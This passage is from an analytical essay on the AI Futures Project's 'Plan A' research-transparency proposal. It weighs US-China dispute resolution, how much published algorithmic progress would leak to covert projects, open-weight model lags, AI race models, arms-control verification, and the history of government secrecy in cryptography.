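### When rivals see the same thing and disagree

In Plan A's account of 2031, a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, which would let a model learn on the job from fairly small amounts of data. Because the research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world soon notice. Many worry that it would undermine safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments developers rely on to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence comes from studying a model before its release, and would no longer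 hold if the model gained new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts it too.

In this scenario, nobody hides anything and publication works as its advocates hope, but the outcome still depends on which president has more leverage. In it, the world is expected to ban practices that most nations consider unsafe, with each nation's view "weighted by bargaining clout".

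*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from July 2026, objects that Plan A explains in detail how each government would see the other's computing, but not how they would decide what to permit. Treaties and contracts usually narrow what the parties can dispute and give them a procedure for settling the rest. This omission may be hard to fix, because two governments that disagree have no majority, and neither is likely to give other countries the deciding vote.

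The critic is especially worried because of how Plan A enforces the deal. Each side would put its new data centres where the other could destroy them, an arrangement the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction. The plan specifies no steps between arguing and destroying a large part of both economies. Nuclear deterrence has the advantage that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas there is no such signal for a dangerous training method, and experts disagree about the danger.

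The AI Futures Project replied to the critique that its team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had made the best choice, but would gladly accept a better design. It added that even a deal in which governments improvise case by case would improve on the present, when they can't see each other's research at all. The critic responded that the lack of structure could stop anyone from signing, because a leader in Beijing or Washington would have to accept a definite danger to reduce one that still seems vague. The definite danger, in the critic's view, is that a rival could cripple the leader's economy for reasons unrelated to AI.

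Seeing the continual-learning research early is probably better than discovering it in a finished product, even without a procedure. But the critic is right that the lack of one makes the deal harder to sign, and it may also make the deal harder to keep. Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a state broke a rule but can't give it a reason to stay in the agreement as the balance of power changes, and puts the plan's own estimate of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at about 48%.

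Formal procedures have a mixed record in disputes between powerful states. The critique's example is dispute settlement at the World Trade Organization. In December 2019, the organization's appeals body lost the quorum it needed to hear cases, after the United States had blocked new appointments. The Biological Weapons Convention lets members take complaints to the Security Council. Russia did so in 2022, accusing the United States of supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, although United Nations officials had said they knew of no such programme. Two Security Council members voted for an investigation, three voted against and ten abstained, and the United States could have vetoed it even if it had won enough votes.

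Kokotajlo sees Plan A as a less formal arrangement, like the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. He told Rodriguez and Cox that hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, instead of signing a treaty and going home. The wartime allies cooperated closely despite distrusting each other, but they had a common enemy and a clear idea of what winning meant, and their cooperation broke down soon after they won. The United States and China have so far taken only a small step in this direction. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for incidents.

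With more precise rules, fewer disputes might reach the two presidents. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that each side can check. This approach works well for a limit on chip-hours but not for continual learning, because in that case the two governments in the scenario agree on what the company did but disagree about whether it is dangerous.

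## Would publication spread dangerous capabilities?

Suppose the two presidents in that scenario agree to ban continual learning. The ban would bind the licensed data centres, but the Chinese company's early results would already be public, and anyone with chips outside the deal could build on them. Plan A makes research visible as it happens, so a method can spread before regulators decide whether it is dangerous. The harm depends on what readers can do with the method and whether they would have learned it anyway.

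### What travels and what stays behind

Ideas spread most easily when they are short, and a few pages can describe an architecture (the arrangement of calculations inside a model), an optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights during training) or the outline of a training recipe. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND Corporation study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts in AI and security. Some of them thought that even the attention mechanism, the central idea in most language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The study found no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect.

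The optimizer Muon shows how fast published research can spread. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, described it in a blog post in December 2024. Within three months the Chinese company Moonshot reported that Muon worked on larger models, and in July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a version of Muon.

Other ingredients, most obviously chips, are harder to pass on. The AI Futures Project also lists huge libraries of training environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score), software designed together with particular hardware, and methods that work only at great scale. DeepSeek's record shows how much these ingredients matter. The company became famous for needing little computing, and reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model. But that figure left out earlier experiments, and Brass-Gershovich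 and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total server spending at around $1.6 billion. Someone who had DeepSeek's papers but no such servers could understand V3 without being able to rebuild it.

Some knowledge is hard to steal but easy to publish. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, more than any engineer could memorize. At 40 bytes a line, 50,000 lines come to two megabytes, which could be sent out of a Plan A campus in two seconds.

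A government can make a journal withdraw a paper, but it can't make readers forget the method or check that they have stopped using it. The method also stays useful for longer than a stolen model would, because a model goes out of date, while a better way of training can improve every model its new owner builds afterwards. The AI Futures Project accepts that once someone discovers a new paradigm, the discovery will go straight to any covert projects and "there's no way to undo that".

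### How much more would leak

The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, and about 47% under filtered transparency, where only auditors see the full research. Under strict algorithmic security, where researchers and auditors are confined to the site and cannot send information out, it expects about 14% to leak.

The first figure is below 100% because some progress consists of large datasets, which would mostly stay inside. The second is high because researchers would remember the ideas after they went home. Publication is therefore responsible only for the difference, which is 20 percentage points compared with filtered transparency and 53 compared with strict security.

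According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. If a covert project receives a share s of this progress and makes none of its own, then after t years each of its chips can do the work of roughly 3^(s × t) chips at the start.

| Policy | Share that leaks | Gain to a covert project after five years | Gain if discovery runs at half speed |
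|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 40 times | 6.3 times |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 13 times | 3.6 times |
| Strict algorithmic security | 14% | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |

At the historical pace, five years of publication would give the covert project three times the effective computing it would have under filtered transparency, as if it had 1.5 million chips instead of 500,000. It would have about 18 times as much as under strict security, a difference that could well decide whether the project succeeds.

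It is doubtful that anyone could achieve strict security, though. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't think protecting insights is hopeless, and they expect most leading developers to manage the lower levels. But the top levels require isolated buildings shielded against stray signals, government vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Some of this may need a government's help. If such measures prove unworkable, the 20-point difference is closer to the real harm from publishing.

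The AI Futures Project calls its estimates very rough, says its members aren't security experts, and would welcome forecasts that include how quickly the leaks happen. Speed matters because a researcher who changes jobs may take an idea to a rival a year after the discovery, whereas a public database would deliver it the same day.

### What happened with reasoning models

AI developers have already run a similar comparison by accident. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and showed that scores rose with more training and more time spent reasoning. It withheld the details of the training method and hid the model's full chain of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

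DeepSeek demonstrated a reasoning model ten weeks later, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, with weights and a paper explaining the method. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap between o1-preview and R1 at 4.3 months. Moonshot described its own reasoning model on the same day as R1, so at least two companies had developed reasoning models without OpenAI's recipe.

DeepSeek had a head start. It had published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview appeared, and anyone could learn from OpenAI's announcement that the general approach worked. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had also trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately. A company with less experience would probably have needed more than four months.

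DeepSeek's paper made the next step much easier. DeepSeek gave a model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and rewarded correct answers. In one experiment, this raised a model's score on a hard American school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%, without any human-written examples of reasoning. Four days after the release, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reported reproducing the basic effect in a small model, on an arithmetic game, for less than $30.

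OpenAI's secrecy delayed a strong competitor by ten weeks to four months, while DeepSeek's openness let a university group reproduce the central idea in days. The group demonstrated the idea but did not build a rival to R1, which still took a lot of computing power.

DeepSeek also found that training a smaller model on a larger model's written reasoning worked better than applying reinforcement learning to the smaller model directly. A 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba scored 47% on the same contest after reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was instead trained on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1.

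This is awkward for Plan A, which secures the weights but puts models' chains of thought in a database that anyone can query. If each of those 800,000 examples took up 20 kilobytes, the whole set would be 16 gigabytes. At one megabyte a second, it could leave the campus in under five hours, and the system would then post a free copy online. A limit that delays the theft of a large model for weeks would barely delay this kind of copying. Regulators could restrict bulk requests for chains of thought, but outsiders checking for forbidden training would want to read those records most.

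### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The lag between closed and open-weight models is a broader measure of how much secrecy delays competitors than one comparison from 2024 and 2025, which can't settle the question. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures, counting the days between a proprietary model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

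Other measurements are similar. On an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla got 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

Sources disagree about whether open models are catching up with closed ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap had widened slightly since the previous October. In Mozilla's analysis, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, which would mean the gap is narrowing.

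The lag in hacking ability matters more for safety, and it seems somewhat longer. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

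Developers of open-weight models may also tune them to well-known tests, which would make them seem closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Its method, however, tends to overstate the lag. The first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky result, and closed models get more chances at one because testers usually run more of them.

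Secret methods explain only part of why open models lag behind closed ones. Closed developers also have more chips, and they have customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could pull ahead by training continually on feedback from their users, which a company that gives its model away may never see. Publishing the training algorithm would not give other developers this feedback.

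These estimates suggest a rough upper limit on how much publication could help the best open developers. If they are four months behind while the frontier companies keep their methods secret, knowing those methods perfectly could move them ahead by about four months at most. The true limit is higher, because researchers measure the lag from a closed model's release, and companies use their best models internally before then. It is also higher for anyone weaker than Moonshot or DeepSeek. A university group or a small state may be years behind, and published methods could save it much more time if it had the chips to use them.

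### Old models, new methods

A small group without many chips could apply a published method to an existing model. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A announcement, one critic objected that the plan assumes new techniques won't make existing open-weight models dangerous. The critic seems to have a point. The weights of the Alibaba model in DeepSeek's test had been public since September 2024, and four months later a new kind of training made the model far better at mathematics. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out methods like this, which developers apply after the expensive first stage of training, because they are cheap enough for a small team or even an individual to use.

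Plan A's count of chips offers little protection here, since a model of that size can run on a single workstation. Its owner can also remove safeguards that would make it refuse dangerous requests. But later training has limits. A model about one-twentieth the size, trained on the same 800,000 examples, scored only 28.9% on the contest. A group that can run only small models may face a similar limit, although nobody can be sure what the limit will be for methods not yet invented.

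Covert projects would also benefit from publication, which the AI Futures Project calls its main drawback. But the covert projects with the most chips would probably belong to the American or Chinese government, and both governments would have auditors inside the research centres even without publication. Another participant in the discussion objected to a plan to share discoveries only between the two governments because, if someone found an extremely efficient algorithm, each government could run it in secret. Withholding research from the public therefore does little to keep it from those most likely to cheat. Publication would mostly give additional access to other states, companies outside the deal and criminals.

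Some of that spread is intentional. The AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the frontier, because it fears that one company or government could otherwise gain overwhelming power. Cotra adds that computing power accounts for another large part of the American lead, which publishing research would not reduce, although Plan A would probably shrink it by other means. Whether faster catching up is good depends a lot on who catches up, since a second company under the same inspectors is a safeguard against the first, while a criminal group with a better hacking model protects no one.

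The third objection is that governments could not undo publication if it proved to be a mistake. One reader observed that total research transparency is nearly the opposite of the usual security advice, and that good arguments for both should make people less sure of either. Governments that are unsure should prefer a policy they can change. They could begin with filtered transparency and publish the archive later if auditing proved inadequate. This is a good argument for moving in steps, but outsiders would have less information during the first years of the deal, when governments would be writing most of its rules.

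### Slowing discovery instead of hiding it

The AI Futures Project's main answer is to develop fewer dangerous methods that could leak. In Plan A, regulators try to make most progress come from larger training runs rather than better algorithms. Where they allow algorithmic work, they favour kinds that don't spread easily, such as large collections of training environments. Publication is supposed to help by making new algorithms, such as neuralese, less profitable. One of the plan's defenders in the project's discussion described this as a benefit.

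The table above shows why this could work: the pace of discovery can matter more than who gets to read the results. If regulators halved that pace, total research transparency would give a covert project a 6.3-fold gain over five years, less than half of what filtered transparency would give it if discovery continued at full speed.

The answer then depends largely on whether regulators can slow discovery. One critic doubts they could slow it by more than a factor of two, and explains why with a hypothetical case. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new dataset that makes its model more pleasant to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter. An overworked American agency opens talks with its Indian counterpart, but European developers and two American companies copy the technique before the talks make progress. A month later, evidence emerges that the technique encourages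 scheming, but every company is already scaling it up.

The story is invented, but it shows a real weakness. Publication gives regulators and competitors the same information at the same time, and competitors can act on it sooner. According to a reader's account of a podcast interview, Romeo Dean, who helped write the plan, accepted that the "load-bearing part" of the slowdown has to come from regulation, not from publication alone.

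Slowing algorithmic progress while the world keeps building data centres could also make a late discovery more dangerous. If researchers miss an easy improvement for years, whoever finds it could run it on far more chips than existed when the deal began. Inspectors could prevent this at the licensed campuses but not in a covert project, which the group already gives about a 10% chance of success.

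The AI Futures Project also replies that it considers poor regulation a bigger danger than covert projects. If research stays secret, officials deciding whether a training method is safe must rely largely on the companies that want to use it.

Publication seems reasonable for methods that need a large data centre, because inspectors can still control the chips. It seems much riskier for a method that would make an existing open-weight model dangerous on a workstation. Public debate might produce an excellent rule against that method, but the people most likely to misuse it would already have it and would be the least likely to obey. A regime could let auditors withhold a narrow class of findings, but companies could then try to hide embarrassing findings in that class.

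### Banning the research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development, has instead drafted a treaty that would prohibit categories of "Restricted Research", broadly the kind that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to enforce. Researchers would not make the discoveries, so there would be nothing to publish or steal.

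Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and tell them what the treaty forbids. The agency would punish violations severely enough to deter them. It would also run a secure system that let scientists who accidentally discovered a forbidden method report it without spreading it.

An international body would check compliance mainly by watching people. Its staff could interview scientists who used to work on restricted topics, monitor where they live and who employs them, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, including former AI companies. The body would report to the treaty's executive council and keep as much as possible confidential.

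The number of people to watch may be small. The draft cites a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model. But his estimate covers only people who can lead the most expensive projects. Many more could find a better algorithm with a modest number of chips, and the estimate will become less relevant as AI models take over more of the research.

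Checking that nobody is thinking about a problem is also harder than checking a training log. Inspectors can ask a mathematician what she has been working on, but the same notes may serve both permitted and forbidden research. Strict enforcement would require broad surveillance powers, and countries would have reason to suspect that inspectors were using interviews to collect secrets. But a ban that some researchers evade can still slow a field, because researchers build on one another's work, and those who can't publish, raise money or recruit students will make slower progress.

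The AI Futures Project takes the idea of a halt seriously and has said that its own version of one "might even be better than Plan A". It worries that restricting what researchers can tell one another would make the public worse at judging risks and safety cases. A supporter of restrictions replied that this matters mainly if companies keep building new models. If they stop, there are no new safety cases to judge, so publication loses much of its value but its dangers remain.

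A ban on AI research would still leave the parties with little published evidence of each other's conduct. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Allies were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Under a ban, journals in every country that signed would stop publishing AI research, whether scientists there had stopped the work or were continuing it in secret.

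## Does knowing a rival's progress slow a race or speed it up?

Secrecy made the nuclear race worse when Flyorov took silence as proof of a bomb project. But a well-known model of an AI race suggests that letting rivals see each other's work may not reduce the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

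The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

### Why a smaller gap means less safety

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between them Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth almost s − Δ to the laggard, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore holds back as long as

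(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The safety level falls to 0.2 if the gap shrinks to 0.1, and to 0.1 if the gap shrinks to 0.05. If the teams are evenly matched, they take no precautions.

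Publishing research shows rivals how far apart their capabilities are, but it also narrows the gap. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that knowing more about capabilities increases the danger, but their formulas give more mixed results. Suppose two teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, again with an enmity of 0.5. The chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public, because a team with a clear lead can see that it has time to be careful. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that skill matters more than cutting corners, keeping them private is slightly safer, with a 19% chance of disaster compared with 23% if they are public.

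These comparisons assume that publication doesn't change the teams' capabilities. If it also halved the range of capabilities, which here runs from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster with public information would rise from 42% to 67%, above the 56% under privacy. Narrowing the range by about a third would cancel the benefit of public information.

More competitors also make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two and the original range, the 42% rises to 67%. The hope in Plan A is that dozens of companies will catch up with the frontier. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms also shifts its resources towards speed.

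### What an enforceable minimum changes

Armstrong and colleagues let teams choose any level of safety, but the same reasoning works if the law sets a minimum, f. A laggard that must meet this minimum can't overtake a leader whose safety is f + Δ or less. The leader can therefore choose the higher of Δ/e and f + Δ, up to a maximum of 1.

| Gap | Leader's safety with no minimum | Leader's safety with an enforced minimum of 0.5 |
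|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A minimum safety level can help even if the leader already meets it. At a gap of 0.2, a minimum of 0.3 would raise the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.5, because the leader would no longer have to worry about a laggard going lower.

This is the best case for publication in the model. Suppose rivals have a gap of 0.2 and no way to check a minimum safety level, so the leader chooses a level of 0.4. Publication cuts the gap to 0.05 but makes a minimum enforceable. The race becomes safer if the minimum is above 0.35 and more dangerous if it is below. Inspectors who could enforce the same minimum without narrowing the gap would make the race safer than publication would. With a minimum of 0.5, the leader would choose 0.7 under inspection and 0.55 under publication.

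Partial enforcement could be worse than none. Suppose the gap is 0.2, the leader obeys a minimum safety level of 0.5, and the laggard secretly ignores it. The laggard can win with safety just under 0.3, which is worth more to it than the 0.25 it would get by letting the leader win. The chance of disaster is then about 70%, compared with 60% without the rule. A covert project in Plan A could win this way if it were close enough to the licensed companies, and published research would help it get closer.

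Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a related result for a setting where one company builds a general model and another adapts it for a particular use. Suitable standards for both companies work as a commitment and can improve safety and performance, but weak standards for only the second company can reduce safety.

Publication could show that a company skipped a required test or used a forbidden training method. Governments would still have to agree on which precautions count towards the minimum, because an inspector can't measure safety in real AI development with a single number from a log.

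### Luck, and how much a small lead is worth

In the original model the highest score always wins, so a tiny advantage is worth almost any risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−m(k₁ − k₂)])

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With m at 1, a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time. With m at 6 it wins 65% of the time, and with m at 20 it wins 88%. As m grows without limit, the leader's choice returns to Δ/e.

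Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with high enmity, private information becomes safer once m, their measure of decisiveness, exceeds about 6. Nobody has measured m for AI. DeepSeek quickly followed OpenAI's reasoning model with its own, which suggests that a few months' lead has not been very decisive so far. But a lead could become far more valuable if the best AI systems start doing most of the research on their successors.

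Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible evidence of the real numbers might have prevented much of this buildup. Their example of public information making a race worse is Sputnik, the Soviet satellite, which showed the Americans that they were slightly behind and prompted them to speed up. The Americans launched their own satellite four months later.

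Both examples are plausible, but they don't test the model very well. Sputnik went up in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, and the same American officials reacted to both, so it is hard to say how much of their haste came from what they could see and how much from what they imagined.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of when states deploy risky technologies, also suggests that a smaller gap isn't always worse. According to the paper, if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But between very hostile rivals, the shared risk can fall when a close laggard catches up. Publication might therefore be more dangerous between two competing companies than between two governments that already expect the worst of each other.

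### Whether anyone can stop

Participants in a race usually have many chances to slow down, which a model leaves out if they choose their level of safety only once. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, worries that openness would take those chances away. He imagines a leading developer that has a working AI but needs another six months to build and test its controls. If competitors have the same algorithms, the developer may have to choose between finishing that work and keeping its lead. It may face the same choice if a safe version of the AI runs much more slowly than an unsafe one. The best open-weight models are now only about four months behind the leading models, so even the current gap might be too short.

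A leader's ability to pause alone matters less if its rivals would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If either firm's AI passes the safety threshold set by this research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In one possible equilibrium, the lagging firm races to catch up, while the leader stops at a certain distance beyond the threshold and waits. Closing the gap then leads both firms to pause, provided that they aren't too far past the threshold.

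This depends on how dangerous the firms think racing is. If racing at full speed would raise both firms' profits at a rate d, and safety research moves at a fraction g of that speed, two level firms prefer keeping pace with safety research to racing when

disaster risk ≥ (1 − g) × d

Firms in the model race if they think the risk is low, however well they can see each other's progress. They count only their own lost profits. If profits grow at 10% a year and safety research moves at half speed, the risk has to be equivalent to at least 5% a year for pacing to persist. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or pacing can persist, so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do.

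Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens if a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product. The longer its rival takes to find out, the bigger the lead the firm can build before the rival responds, and the harder it is to keep both firms pacing. Immediate publication would remove most of that delay, but so would publishing regular, trustworthy measurements of capability, which would reveal much less about how to catch up.

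A more limited disclosure can still speed up a race. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, studies a company that publishes proof that its AI has a dangerous ability. The proof helps others defend themselves, but it also suggests to a competitor that the company has made progress. Suppose 60% of the companies that find such a danger are well advanced, and a competitor speeds up whenever it thinks a company is at least 50% likely to be well advanced. If the law required every company to publish the warning and nothing else, the competitor would speed up after every warning. With full research records, it could see which companies were well advanced and would speed up only in response to those.

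Ding uses OpenAI as an example of how little information a competitor needs to start racing. The company reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That race was for a mathematical result, but it suggests that secrecy won't necessarily stop rivals from racing either, because they will react to rumours.

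### Enough transparency, but not too much

Rivals might not agree to let each other see their progress, even if doing so would make both safer. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states could usually prove they were keeping an agreement by letting inspectors in. They rarely do, because inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also learn how to attack or outcompete the inspected state. A deal therefore has to allow enough inspection to detect cheating without making the inspected state too vulnerable.

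The first condition concerns deterrence. Suppose that in each short period a secret weapons programme succeeds with probability λ. If it hasn't yet succeeded, the other side detects it with probability τ. Leaving out discounting, which matters little over a short period, cheating doesn't pay if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is the surplus from the deal, which the watching state can use as a reward. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. If S is 2, G is 10 and k is 0.2, detection has to work at least 33% of the time when λ is 0.1 and about 88% of the time when λ is 0.2.

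Publishing AI research would probably raise both τ and λ, since a covert project could use everyone else's methods. In the example, raising detection from 33% to 80% would not be enough if publication also doubled the covert project's chance of success. Coe and Vaynman also assume that everyone notices when the weapon is ready, which is why λ appears on the left-hand side. A state might be able to hide a finished AI model, and deterrence would then depend more on catching the work in progress.

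The second condition limits how much the inspections can reveal. The watching state could exploit what it has learned, and the watched state could shut the inspectors out and start arming. If those two options together are worth more than the deal, one side will break it. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum openness needed for deterrence is below the maximum that is safe. If spies and satellites already provide enough information, the states can make a deal without inspections. They can't make any deal if that information is insufficient and the minimum is above the maximum.

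Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, largely because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general arms limits without inspections.

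AI research records have nearly every feature that Coe and Vaynman expect to make this conflict severe. A forbidden experiment is small and can look much like a permitted one, so inspectors have to examine the records closely. The records also contain trade secrets, and perhaps military work or unpatched software flaws. A government that left the agreement would still know what it had learned from them.

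The harm would also fall more heavily on a leader, which would lose more than it gained by exchanging research, whereas two equal companies would each gain about as much as they lost. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, suggest a bargain based on this imbalance, in which the leader shares some technology and the laggard agrees not to pursue another kind. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such a bargain works only for gaps of certain sizes. Mandated openness would weaken it because the laggard would get most of the leader's discoveries anyway, though the leader could still threaten to stop publishing new ones.

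Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives some grounds for optimism. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and almost every country discloses its nuclear energy facilities. Baker thinks secrecy could become a manageable problem for AI treaties too if engineers develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the data and software on them. This supports narrow inspections rather than publishing research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of AI restraint, counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman describe, so its estimates don't address this objection.

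### Do shared algorithms remove the reason to race?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* offers a more ambitious answer to the shrinking gap. It argues that better algorithms are AI companies' main advantage over one another, so if companies had to share them, they would have little reason to race for more. Under the plan, for example, companies would no longer need to research neuralese just in case a rival was doing so.

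This would remove some of the fear behind a race, but not all of the profit. Suppose a company could earn an extra $100 million for every month that it alone had neuralese, and developing it would cost $200 million. The project would be profitable if competitors needed more than two months to copy it. They might take longer if the work were secret, but only a few weeks if they could follow it in public from the start, so publication could well stop the project. But an equally lucrative improvement that cost $20 million would pay for itself in about six days, and companies would still compete to find it.

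Bostrom gives two reasons why a developer can benefit from being first even when anyone may use its idea. Copying takes time, so the originator has a short monopoly. The originator may also own something else that the idea makes more valuable. His example is a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore and profits from its own deposits even if other companies use the same method. In AI, the equivalent assets would be chips, private data and customers. A company with ten times as many chips as its rivals might gain the most from a better algorithm even if everyone received it on the same day.

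The objection is even stronger if AI does much of the research. A company with better AI for only a month could use it to find the next improvement, and then the one after that. Plan A would make those discoveries public too and limit how fast companies could make them, so the advantage should not grow indefinitely. But then the regulators' limits would account for much of the effect that the argument attributes to shared algorithms.

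In the race model, safety without a minimum equals the gap divided by enmity (Δ/e), so a smaller gap does no harm if enmity falls by the same proportion. If publication cut the gap from 0.2 to 0.05, enmity would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.125 to keep safety at 0.4. Sharing algorithms might reduce enmity somewhat, since a company that lost the race would still have the winner's methods, but it would not have the winner's profits, and a losing government would not have the winner's military power. Bostrom suggests that developers could also own shares in one another or set up joint research ventures. Cross-ownership would give a company a stake in its rival's success without either company handing over its research.

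## What happened when governments tried to keep cryptography secret?

Cryptography is a real case to compare with the race models. For decades the American and British governments tried to keep the best research in the field to themselves.

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, usually a long number, so that only someone with the right key can read it. Signals intelligence agencies design ciphers to protect their own government's messages and break those that protect everyone else's. Published research can make both jobs harder. It may teach a foreign government to build a better cipher, or expose a flaw in one the agency's own government uses.

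The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a near-monopoly on cryptography from the early 1950s until about 1970. In 1981, a lecturer at the NSA told colleagues that this was worth defending because the Soviet Union had published almost nothing about its ciphers in more than 30 years. The NSA was spending tens of millions of dollars trying to learn the kind of information about Soviet ciphers that the Soviets could read for free about American ones. Ciphers also stay in use for a long time, so one published idea could shorten the life of machines already in the field. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that some American equipment then in service dated from soon after the Second World War.

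The NSA's monopoly left few outsiders who could check its work. In 1976 the US government's standards office knew of fewer than 50 cryptographic researchers outside the agency.

### One discovery, made twice

With a conventional cipher, the sender and recipient need the same secret key, so somebody has to deliver it safely beforehand. In the 1960s this was a problem for the British armed forces, which used vast quantities of keys. James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, assumed like everyone else that this delivery was unavoidable.

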